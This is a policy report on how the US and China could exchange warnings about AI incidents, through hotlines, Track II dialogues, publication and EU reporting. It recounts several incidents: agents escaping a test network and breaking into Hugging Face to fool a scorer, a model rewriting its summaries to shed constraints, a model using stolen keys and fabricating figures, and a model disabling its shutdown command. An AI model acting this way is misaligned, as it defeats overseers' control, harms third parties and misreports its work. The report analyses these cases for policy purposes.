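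In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The line and the arrangements for using it were in order, but China was protesting against the shootdown, and taking the call would have weakened the protest.

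Beijing has treated regular military talks in a similar way. It suspended several in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and agreed at the November 2023 summit to resume them. Many Chinese strategists also distrust crisis lines on principle, because they think a reliable way to contain accidents makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast.

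Military contact has expanded in 2026. After the September summit, the two governments said they would speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for a working group on crisis communication and prevention. From 18 to 20 November, while the presidents were in Shenzhen, officers met in Shanghai to discuss how ships and aircraft can avoid unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* reports both November meetings. It also reports a September meeting between the American commander for the Indo-Pacific and the Chinese general responsible for the Taiwan Strait, which ended a two-year freeze in talks at their level.

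But the two militaries have still not finished the memorandum on preventing accidents that Beijing disclosed after the September summit. The Korea Times cites a report that disagreements within the American administration have slowed progress, so the delays do not come only from Beijing. Rules for ships and aircraft are also much easier to write than rules for AI agents, since both sides can usually see where a ship is and whose flag it flies.

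### What the record predicts for an AI channel

The military record suggests that scheduled meetings on AI will continue only while relations are good. The AI dialogue began in a year of unusually warm relations, in which the presidents had met three times by November. It has not yet been through a crisis like the one that followed Pelosi's visit.

The AI dialogue's place within the trade talks could help or harm it. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, and neither government will abandon the talks lightly because both want something from them. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rules. But if the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too, even if neither side had any complaint about AI.

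Urgent calls are harder to predict. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans called after the damage was done, when the two countries were already arguing about who was to blame. Some AI incidents would be similar. Suppose a Chinese power company finds an AI agent built by an American developer in its control systems, and Beijing calls to ask whether this is an attack. The American official on duty may not know, because the developer is still searching its logs and its lawyers have advised it to say nothing. That official has the same reason not to answer as the Chinese officials had in 2001.

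An early warning is a different kind of call because China would have an obvious reason to answer it. If the United States calls to say that an agent escaped from a test an hour ago and is heading for Chinese servers, China can still protect those servers and loses no face by listening. The failures of 2001 and 2023 are weak evidence of how China would receive such a call. They do suggest that the channel should have staff on duty who may take a message without first asking their leaders for permission. Waiting a few hours for instructions could use up most of the time that the warning was meant to provide.

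Near misses and dangerous test results usually allow more time. If a model has switched off its monitoring software in a laboratory, a rival can generally still use the news a week later. Officials could share such findings at a scheduled session of the dialogue, where nobody is accusing anyone and the right experts can attend. Regular meetings may matter more than a hotline for much of what developers could learn from each other. They would also make a hotline more likely to work, because the people answering it would already know each other. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

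### How much can the relationship bear?

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. VOA reports that he attributes this to how close the race between the two countries is. He does see some value in talks, which could help each government understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them.

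The American government's conduct since September largely supports him. In the interview where he described the understanding on military AI, Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He is the official who is supposed to arrange an exchange of warnings with China, and it's hard to imagine him approving a message that explains in detail how an American laboratory's controls failed.

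Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has more limited hopes for the talks. He told VOA that the most realistic goal is to start discussing how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but she thought even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. According to VOA's summary of the experts' views, a first exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's assessment of the risks could show that both governments are serious about keeping the channel open.

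These views are compatible. McGuire estimates how far the two governments can go, while Bresnick and Sisson point out that a small step would still be worth taking. An exchange about recent incidents is probably within McGuire's limit, because several of the worst are already public. American officials could walk Chinese officials through the break-in at Hugging Face, which is already public, and add a detail or two about what finally stopped the agents. Chinese officials could describe a comparable case, if they have one. Neither side would give away much, and each would learn whether the other was willing to answer questions.

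## What do unofficial US–China dialogues pass on?

American and Chinese experts outside government have discussed the dangers of AI far more often than their governments have. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, while officials had held one formal meeting on AI. The unofficial meetings have produced shared vocabulary and many policy proposals. There appears to be no public case of them passing on news of a previously unknown AI failure.

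### How a Track II meeting works

Think tanks and universities run most Track II meetings, and the private experts they invite speak for themselves. Many of these meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who attended several Track II talks on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, said people speak more candidly because they don't have to reach a public consensus, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

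The same confidentiality makes it harder to pass on a usable warning. An American professor could tell a developer that some Chinese company's agent had escaped from its test network. If she is not allowed to say who told her, the developer's engineers cannot ask that person how the agent got out.

Participants often brief officials afterwards, and officials sometimes use the meetings for their own purposes. Sarah Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council when Beijing suspended military talks in 2022. She told KPBS that the Americans used Track II meetings to suggest at what level and on which topics the talks might resume, and then negotiated the details through formal channels.

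Governments tolerate these meetings partly because they can disown the results, according to David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He adds that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and depend on outside experts for these. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which runs an economic dialogue that includes AI, told KPBS that each side also learns from the talks what the other's red lines are and how it makes decisions.

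### A common vocabulary

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security began in October 2019. The teams have met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of Biden's presidency, was leading the American delegation in early 2025. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is one of the leading Chinese participants.

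Early on, the teams found that they needed to know what the other side meant by its terms. According to Brookings, the American and Chinese experts wrote parallel glossaries. Readers can compare the two definitions of a term to see where the sides disagree, whereas a single agreed definition can take years to negotiate and may hide the disagreement behind a vague phrase. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Tsinghua centre counts three reports on terminology from the project.

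This work is modest, but the incident channel needs something like it because its founding texts don't define "AI incidents". If each government listed the events it would include, officials could see where the lists differ before an emergency, though they would not have to resolve every difference by then.

### Proposals for handling emergencies

The best-known proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the United States and other countries. The series was launched in 2023 by Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award-winning computer scientists; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs it. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from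 around the world to mitigate extreme risks* for the first four meetings and on Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) for the fifth.

| Meeting | Among the participants or signatories | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The four founders; Karine Perset of the OECD | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
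| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton; the head of Zhipu AI; ByteDance's head of research | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, or enables cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Emergency preparedness agreements; safety guarantees from developers; research on verification |
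| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton; Bowman; a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun | Safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release; red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | The four founders | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Venice statement came closest to proposing an incident system. Its signatories wanted an international body to coordinate preparations, and wrote that experts and safety authorities "should establish incident reporting and contingency plans", as quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. That sentence doesn't specify who would report to whom or how soon.

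The London statement is more specific about cyber threats. Its signatories expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments to work with industry on sharing "AI-enabled cyber threat indicators", and called arrangements between the leading AI countries essential. An indicator might be a piece of malicious code or an attacker's internet address. A Chinese developer that found a gang using its model to break into hospitals could send such details to an American developer, which could then look for the same gang among its own users.

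This proposal covers discoveries of misuse, which are probably the easiest warnings for a rival to send because a third party is at fault. It would not require a developer to admit that its own agent had escaped. The signatories mention loss of control only to say that current cybersecurity problems should serve as a warning of it.

The Brookings–Tsinghua participants have come closer to that harder case. In an essay written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao proposed stronger communication channels for major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. She argued that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested that Track II talks could work out which strategic weapons, besides nuclear ones, should stay under human control.

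Other series have discussed AI too. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department held their third Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with about 40 participants. They discussed possible cooperation on AI alongside trade and political trust, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told Global Times that the format lets participants take assessments and proposals to government departments. But the party department hosting the dialogue handles foreign relations, while any AI failures reported in China go to the cyberspace and police authorities.

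### Has anyone passed on an incident?

The closest documented example is the Shanghai meeting of July 2025. The signatories of its statement collected findings of dangerous behaviour, in the form of examples and case studies of AI systems undermining their creators' safety controls. They then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. The *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, reports that Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials.

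Anyone could read the statement, so the officials and executives probably learned little that they could not have found in published safety research. But a busy executive who may never open a technical report on deceptive models is likely to listen when a Nobel laureate explains it at a meeting and can answer questions.

An incident warning would go further, because it would concern a specific failure that was not yet public. No such warning is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that none has been sent, because a warning that worked would probably stay secret. Still, a developer cannot count on receiving one, since no known Track II series has regularly sent them.

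At a public event in October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two sides start with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents of concern, including incidents already in the news (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Chan had the official dialogue in mind, but the approach would suit Track II at least as well, because scientists could examine a publicly known failure together without any government having to admit anything.

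### Have governments adopted the proposals?

Beran's account is the best evidence that Track II talks can influence official ones. She was in government at the time and describes how the idea moved between the two, and the military talks did resume after the November 2023 summit. But the talks were not about AI, and the Americans were using the dialogue to test their own idea.

In AI, the strongest candidate for an idea that unofficial dialogues passed on to governments is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the US and Chinese leaders agreed on in November 2024. Brookings lists an emphasis on human control of nuclear decisions among the results of its dialogue with Tsinghua. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in Track II talks on military AI, told KPBS that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject.

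The order of events and the close match in subject fit his claim. But Shanahan is judging work he took part in, and the United States had already adopted the principle for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Kahl was then the Pentagon's policy chief and later led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, so the idea may have passed from government to the dialogue as well as the other way. The unofficial talks could still have changed China's willingness to endorse the principle jointly. It seems likely that they helped, but the public evidence doesn't support the phrase "only possible".

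The evidence that unofficial dialogues led to the 2026 incident channel is weaker. Xiao called for better communication about major incidents a few months before the presidents agreed to the channel, and the Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years earlier. But the governments had other reasons to reach the same idea. They already had military hotlines to copy, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July gave them a recent example of what could go wrong. No official has publicly traced the channel to a Track II proposal.

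Experts' advice can also reach governments and make little difference. In April 2024, Kahl and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, published areas of consensus from their dialogue and suggested subjects for the coming official talks in Geneva. The two governments still arrived in May with different agendas. Hass now calls that meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, asserts in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that Track II statements have informed official negotiations. That may well be true, but officials who have read such statements can still begin talks without an agreed agenda.

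### What participants don't know and can't say

Most participants have no private incidents to report, because people such as retired generals and professors of international relations do not see developers' internal logs. The published signatory lists for the first four IDAIS meetings include people from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun, but Bowman is the only signatory listed as an employee of an American frontier developer. Even a company scientist who knows of a failure would normally need the employer's permission to describe it to a competitor.

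Governments have their own reasons to keep such details private. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that the talks could accidentally reveal a country's offensive or dual-use AI capabilities. Suppose an American scientist explains how a model helped a tester find flaws in power-grid software. The listeners learn about a danger, but also roughly what American models can do to a power grid.

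Many Chinese participants work for state universities or government research institutes and are unlikely to attend against Beijing's wishes. Chan told the October event that official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. Travel to the United States has also become harder. In early 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit, and Washington has tightened visa scrutiny of Chinese researchers in sensitive fields. Meeting elsewhere avoids some of these obstacles, and none of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States.

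Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages less with these dialogues than earlier administrations did. Kennedy said that Track II talks can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of official leadership.

Critics' deeper objections are that the talks give Beijing a stage for its own message and let each side collect intelligence on the other. There is some support for the first. At the August dialogue, the head of the party's International Department called on both countries to reject "zero-sum games", a standard theme of Chinese diplomacy. Xiao's essay combines its proposals on incidents with an appeal to Washington to stop treating China only as a strategic rival. A proposal for incident reporting may be sound even if its author has other aims, but American officials will judge it with those aims in mind.

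The intelligence objection is harder to answer, because some supporters of dialogue count the intelligence gained as a benefit. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were defending official talks, but Chinese security officials could reach the same conclusion about unofficial ones and tell their scientists to share nothing new.

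Organisers reply that the talks never depended on trust. Edelman says that mutual interest sustains the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since neither country wants terrorists to acquire AI-assisted biological weapons or a misunderstanding to start a war. Hass responds to doubts about its pace by saying that some rounds seem to achieve nothing before a later one makes quick progress. Both replies leave open whether the talks give a rival useful information.

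*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that the danger of cooperation depends on the subject. The team includes people connected with IDAIS, among them Bengio and two Safe AI Forum staff members. They accept that cooperation could expose secrets, improve a rival's models or create opportunities for sabotage, and they name tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities as a sensitive area. They consider shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems more suitable. By that reasoning, a Track II group could safely design an incident-reporting form, but filling it in with a real case would be riskier.

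At the October event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed technical exchanges that would fit within these limits. He suggested that the two countries compare how to assess the risk of losing control of a model, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that can contain them. Chinese and American engineers could compare network designs for these environments without either side describing an escape. They would learn how to prevent some failures, but would still have no way to find out that one had just occurred.

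## How much reaches a rival through publication?

American and Chinese developers have both publicly described misbehaviour by their agents since late 2025. These accounts contain more usable detail than anything known to have passed through official or unofficial talks, but most came out weeks or months after the event, and the developers chose what to include.

### How long the incidents took to come out

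The table covers incidents that came to light in 2026. The delay is the time from the start of an incident to its first disclosure outside the company whose systems caused it.

| Incident | When it happened | First disclosure | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to the internet so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | About 11 months |
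| OpenAI agents share working files through a public website | April 2026 | 16 September | OpenAI | About 5 months |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during security tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the Australian government only | OpenAI | 84 days |
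| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 5 days |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Early October, to the police | Anthropic | Roughly 2 months |
| Agents on Tencent's systems try to get round limits on Alibaba's map service | 28 September–8 October | 4 October | Swarmchasers, a research group | 6 days |

The two quickest disclosures came from outsiders. Whenever a developer had to notice its own failure and decide to disclose it, the delay was about two months or more. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and outsiders can catch only failures that leave traces they can see. But the pattern also appears outside the table. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Meta and the Beijing developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents "months after the fact".

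In another case, the developer disclosed an incident only after researchers had reported it. On 4 September, a team led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

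### What other developers could learn from the Hugging Face break-in

Details of the Hugging Face break-in came out in stages over six weeks. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either until it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they had already been revoked, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts an OpenAI conference talk.

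OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been taking a test of hacking ability without their usual safeguards and had escaped from a restricted network through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It named the software a week later. Hugging Face published a post-mortem on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Forlini, 2026).

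A Chinese developer running similar tests could therefore have started checking its network restrictions eight days after the attack ended, without waiting for the full report. But the early account was less reliable about the agents' goals. OpenAI said in July that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A developer that relied on the July account might have secured its answer keys but overlooked its scorer.

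Earlier publication might have helped prevent the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared system and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service, the company opened a security incident. It closed some of the gaps and resumed testing. Both episodes were near misses, at least for outsiders. Forlini reports that OpenAI first disclosed the agents' message exchange on 5 August, in the conference talk that Willison describes. That was about ten weeks after the internal team had seen it and three weeks after the break-in.

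OpenAI could not have published a full warning in May, because the people who later handled the July outage did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. But even a short note that agents in separate tests had found a way to talk to each other would have given other laboratories something to look for.

Publication was also too slow to establish who was responsible while the attack was under way. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind the main intrusion nine days after it began. If the victim had been a Chinese state company, Washington would have had no explanation to give Beijing during those nine days.

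### Eighty-four days between allies

OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had entered the Medicare portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The delay occurred even though Australia has its own AI safety institute and OpenAI has a team there. Rivalry cannot explain it, because Australia is an American ally.

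Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the delay through emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI seems not to have noticed the episode for about 55 days. By 12 August its security team had found it in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

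The public had to wait even longer, until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare case in late September, during the UN General Assembly. OpenAI had published six reports of misbehaviour on 16 September, but they did not include this case. Two days later, the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to put nothing in the public domain "without mutual agreement". The request was reasonable while his staff were still checking what the agent had done, but the silence also kept other governments with similar portals from checking theirs.

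A Chinese agency would probably have waited at least as long. OpenAI would have had to find a contact and work out whether it could write to them, and the recipient would have had to believe the message. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said that the agency's mailbox attracts hoaxes. Chinese officials would find an email in which an American AI company admits to having been inside a government server even stranger than Australian officials did.

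### OpenAI's new timetable

OpenAI introduced a voluntary disclosure procedure alongside its six reports on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its instructions or limits, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives deadlines of six business days for cases ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed period for complex ones. OpenAI had conceded that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

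Six business days would be a great improvement on eleven months, but the deadlines apply to the cases that matter least to outsiders. Cases that affect a third party generally go on the slow track, where OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face case would have gone on this track. The Medicare breach would have gone on it too.

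The six reports still gave foreign developers examples of behaviour to look for. In one case, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. In another, a model asked for a company's earnings searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission, and made up the figures when it still could not get them. A Chinese engineer could search her own logs for either pattern. She could not tell how much effort the search deserves, because the reports describe individual instances and, as OpenAI warned, do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

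### What Chinese developers and agencies publish

Chinese developers have reported similar behaviour, mostly in research papers on other subjects. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that while Alibaba researchers were training an agent called ROME, they found it doing things it had not been told to do and the task did not require. In the most striking instance, it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address, which could have undermined the firewall and the researchers' control of the agent.

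DeepSeek followed in September 2026 with *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, which explains the infrastructure on which the company trains its agents and includes a section on what went wrong there. Agents searched the platform's own files for leftover answers. When the engineers restricted access to those files, an agent tried to get round the restriction. Other agents crashed the systems they were running on. The engineers concluded that checking an agent's final answer cannot reliably show whether it solved the task as intended.

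OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own investigation, in which agents had also cheated on tasks by searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their environment. Two companies in rival blocs, with no known exchange of incident reports, found the same kind of fault within months of each other. This is good evidence that a failure in one bloc can be a warning of one in the other. DeepSeek's engineers also described a countermeasure and how an agent tried to defeat it, which is the kind of information a foreign engineer needs.

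But such information is easy to miss in a long technical paper. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* described Tencent's case as apparently the first known incident of rogue agent actions acknowledged by a major Chinese company. Alibaba's researchers had published their own case about ten months earlier. The newspaper may not have counted findings in research papers, but a busy safety team abroad could easily overlook them.

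Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, publishes test results that are easier to find. In a July 2025 risk report, it assessed recent frontier models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication, and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. Such reports help foreign readers compare testing methods and results, but they cover only what models can do in tests, so they would not alert anyone to an agent that had escaped the week before.

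Chinese agencies also issue public warnings. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned that OpenClaw, an open-source agent program created by an Austrian developer, could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks if they configured it badly. The warning revealed little, since no Chinese company had written the program, and it was useful abroad because people there were running the same software.

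### The Tencent case and the silence around it

Outsiders exposed the Tencent incident, as they had OpenAI's posts on the German wiki. Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts by agents to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The agents were looking for details such as the usual entrances of parks and zoos, and when Amap blocked their routine requests, some tried access keys found in public code. Most attempts failed. TechRadar's *'Thanks again for your help!'* reports that the researchers published a first account on 4 October, while the activity continued. They published a fuller report on 14 October, and Tencent responded two days later.

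This was a minor incident, and no Chinese case on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in is publicly known. Some industry insiders say Chinese systems are not yet sophisticated enough to go rogue in an alarming way, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks some Chinese systems could already "cause some real trouble". He says Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might damage the reputations they are already struggling to build abroad.

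Some evidence supports Chan's explanation. Fangcun AI, a testing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, examined a small DeepSeek model in October and found it clearly safer than its predecessors. It also found that in some tests, when the model had information that it was about to be shut down but no clear instructions on how to respond, it disabled the shutdown command and kept working. Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, said that DeepSeek puts much more effort into safety than before but does not announce it. If a company keeps quiet even about its improvements, outsiders can infer little from a lack of reported failures about how many it has had.

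Fangcun is one of a handful of independent testers in China, so foreign developers depend heavily on what Chinese companies volunteer or what researchers abroad can observe. American security companies have reported that Moonshot's Kimi models got online when they should not have, or could be tricked into giving recipes for biological weapons. These companies can run such tests with only access to the model, but they would probably not see an incident inside Moonshot's own network.

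### When a warning is also an accusation

A developer that discovers misuse of its model often also identifies the people responsible, or believes it has. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic, which had detected the campaign in mid-September, said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Chinese officials rejected the accusation and said China opposes hacking.

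Chinese developers could have used the report's account of how the operators misled Claude about the purpose of their requests and then left most of the work to it, because a criminal gang could try the same with a Chinese model. But no Chinese official could welcome this part of the report without appearing to accept the rest. Several security researchers also criticised Anthropic for publishing little technical evidence that others could use to check its claims, which made the accusation easier to dismiss.

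In September 2026, weeks before Xi's state visit, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai and said the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures, according to Boston 25 News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

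Tencent reacted very differently to Swarmchasers. The paper traced the agents to Tencent's cloud but could not identify the underlying models, and it did not accuse China's government of anything. Tencent replied that the agents came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. It also said it took the findings very seriously and was tightening its network controls and monitoring.

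The cases differ in more than attribution. Tencent is a company protecting its customers' trust, its agents had bothered a service owned by another Chinese company, and nobody had accused it of espionage. Still, the contrast fits the plausible explanation that a company can admit a fault and fix it, whereas a government accused of hostile intent has little to gain from discussing the details. Omitting the accusation would also have a drawback, because targets of foreign state espionage need to know who is spying on them.

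### Papers with authors on both sides

Scientists can also share information by working together. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017, when China overtook Britain, Americans have co-written more AI safety papers with Chinese researchers than with those from any other country.

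These figures are easy to overinterpret. A large majority of AI safety papers by American researchers have no foreign co-author. The comparison also leaves out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so it doesn't cover the years in which agents became capable enough to cause the incidents described here. There appears to be no newer count.

Co-authors can tell each other about failed experiments that never made it into the paper. Joint research is therefore a promising way to share university laboratories' findings about dangerous AI behaviour. Like Track II talks, it is poorly suited to sharing information about incidents, because academics rarely see developers' logs.

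### What stays unpublished

Most published accounts concern events that had already caused some harm or embarrassment, but OpenAI has published a few near misses without outside pressure. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. The post is unusually useful because it covers the remedy as well as the failure. However, nobody outside the company can tell how many similar episodes it has left out.

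Developers are also unlikely to report a failed test if they fix the problem before release, because the finished model passes and they have no commercial reason to describe the version that failed. A rival whose own model is still at that earlier stage would learn more from the failed test than from the passed one.

Even a long report may omit what engineers most want to know. Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face includes neither code nor the instructions its researchers gave the agents. The test they used, ExploitGym, comes with standard instructions that a company can alter. Another laboratory planning the same test would want to know whether OpenAI had altered them, since the wording might have encouraged the agents to go further. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about this.

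In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when an attacker has compromised an AI agent. Their list includes the agent's memory, its tools, how much autonomy it had, the messages it exchanged and the steps that led to the incident. They suggest the same description could serve for incidents the agent itself causes. Much of this material can expose trade secrets or personal data, so a company's reviewers have good reason to remove it before publication. The company could include more in a private report to one recipient, but American export rules treat published research more leniently than a private transfer to a Chinese company.

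Without those details, a foreign developer may be unable to tell whether the failure could happen in its own systems. Pustozerova and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem even for people who have the full record. Delay makes it harder, because companies eventually delete their logs. The EU's minimum retention period for high-risk systems is six months. If a developer kept its logs only that long and read in September 2026 about the model that had uploaded a file the previous October, it could no longer check whether one of its own models had done the same at the time.

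## Can third countries and international bodies carry warnings between blocs?

A confidential report can include details that a developer would never publish. The EU's AI Office appears to be the only body outside the United States and China with a legal right to such reports from frontier developers in both countries. The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. If OpenAI and DeepSeek both offered models with systemic risk there, both would have to report serious incidents to the office. OpenAI has sent reports, but no Chinese developer is publicly known to have done so.

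### Do Chinese developers report to Brussels?

The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the parameters a model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. DeepSeek reported that V3, its leading model of December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The reporting duty would therefore not have applied to V3 unless the European Commission had designated it because of its capabilities. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some have probably crossed the threshold.

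Giving away a model with systemic risk does not remove the duty, because the act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to such models (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). But free distribution makes incidents harder for the developer to notice. If a German company runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, the developer does not see the logs and may never hear of a failure.

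OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code of Practice, which sets the reporting deadlines in days. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, and none appears to have joined since. About 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among them, according to Zhang Ying's 2026 article *欧盟的"有条件需要"* on the Chinese site Huxiu. Zhang thinks signing could help Chinese developers enter the European market but might conflict with China's limits on sending frontier model weights abroad. A Chinese developer that has not signed the Code of Practice must still report serious incidents, but it has not accepted the code's deadlines.

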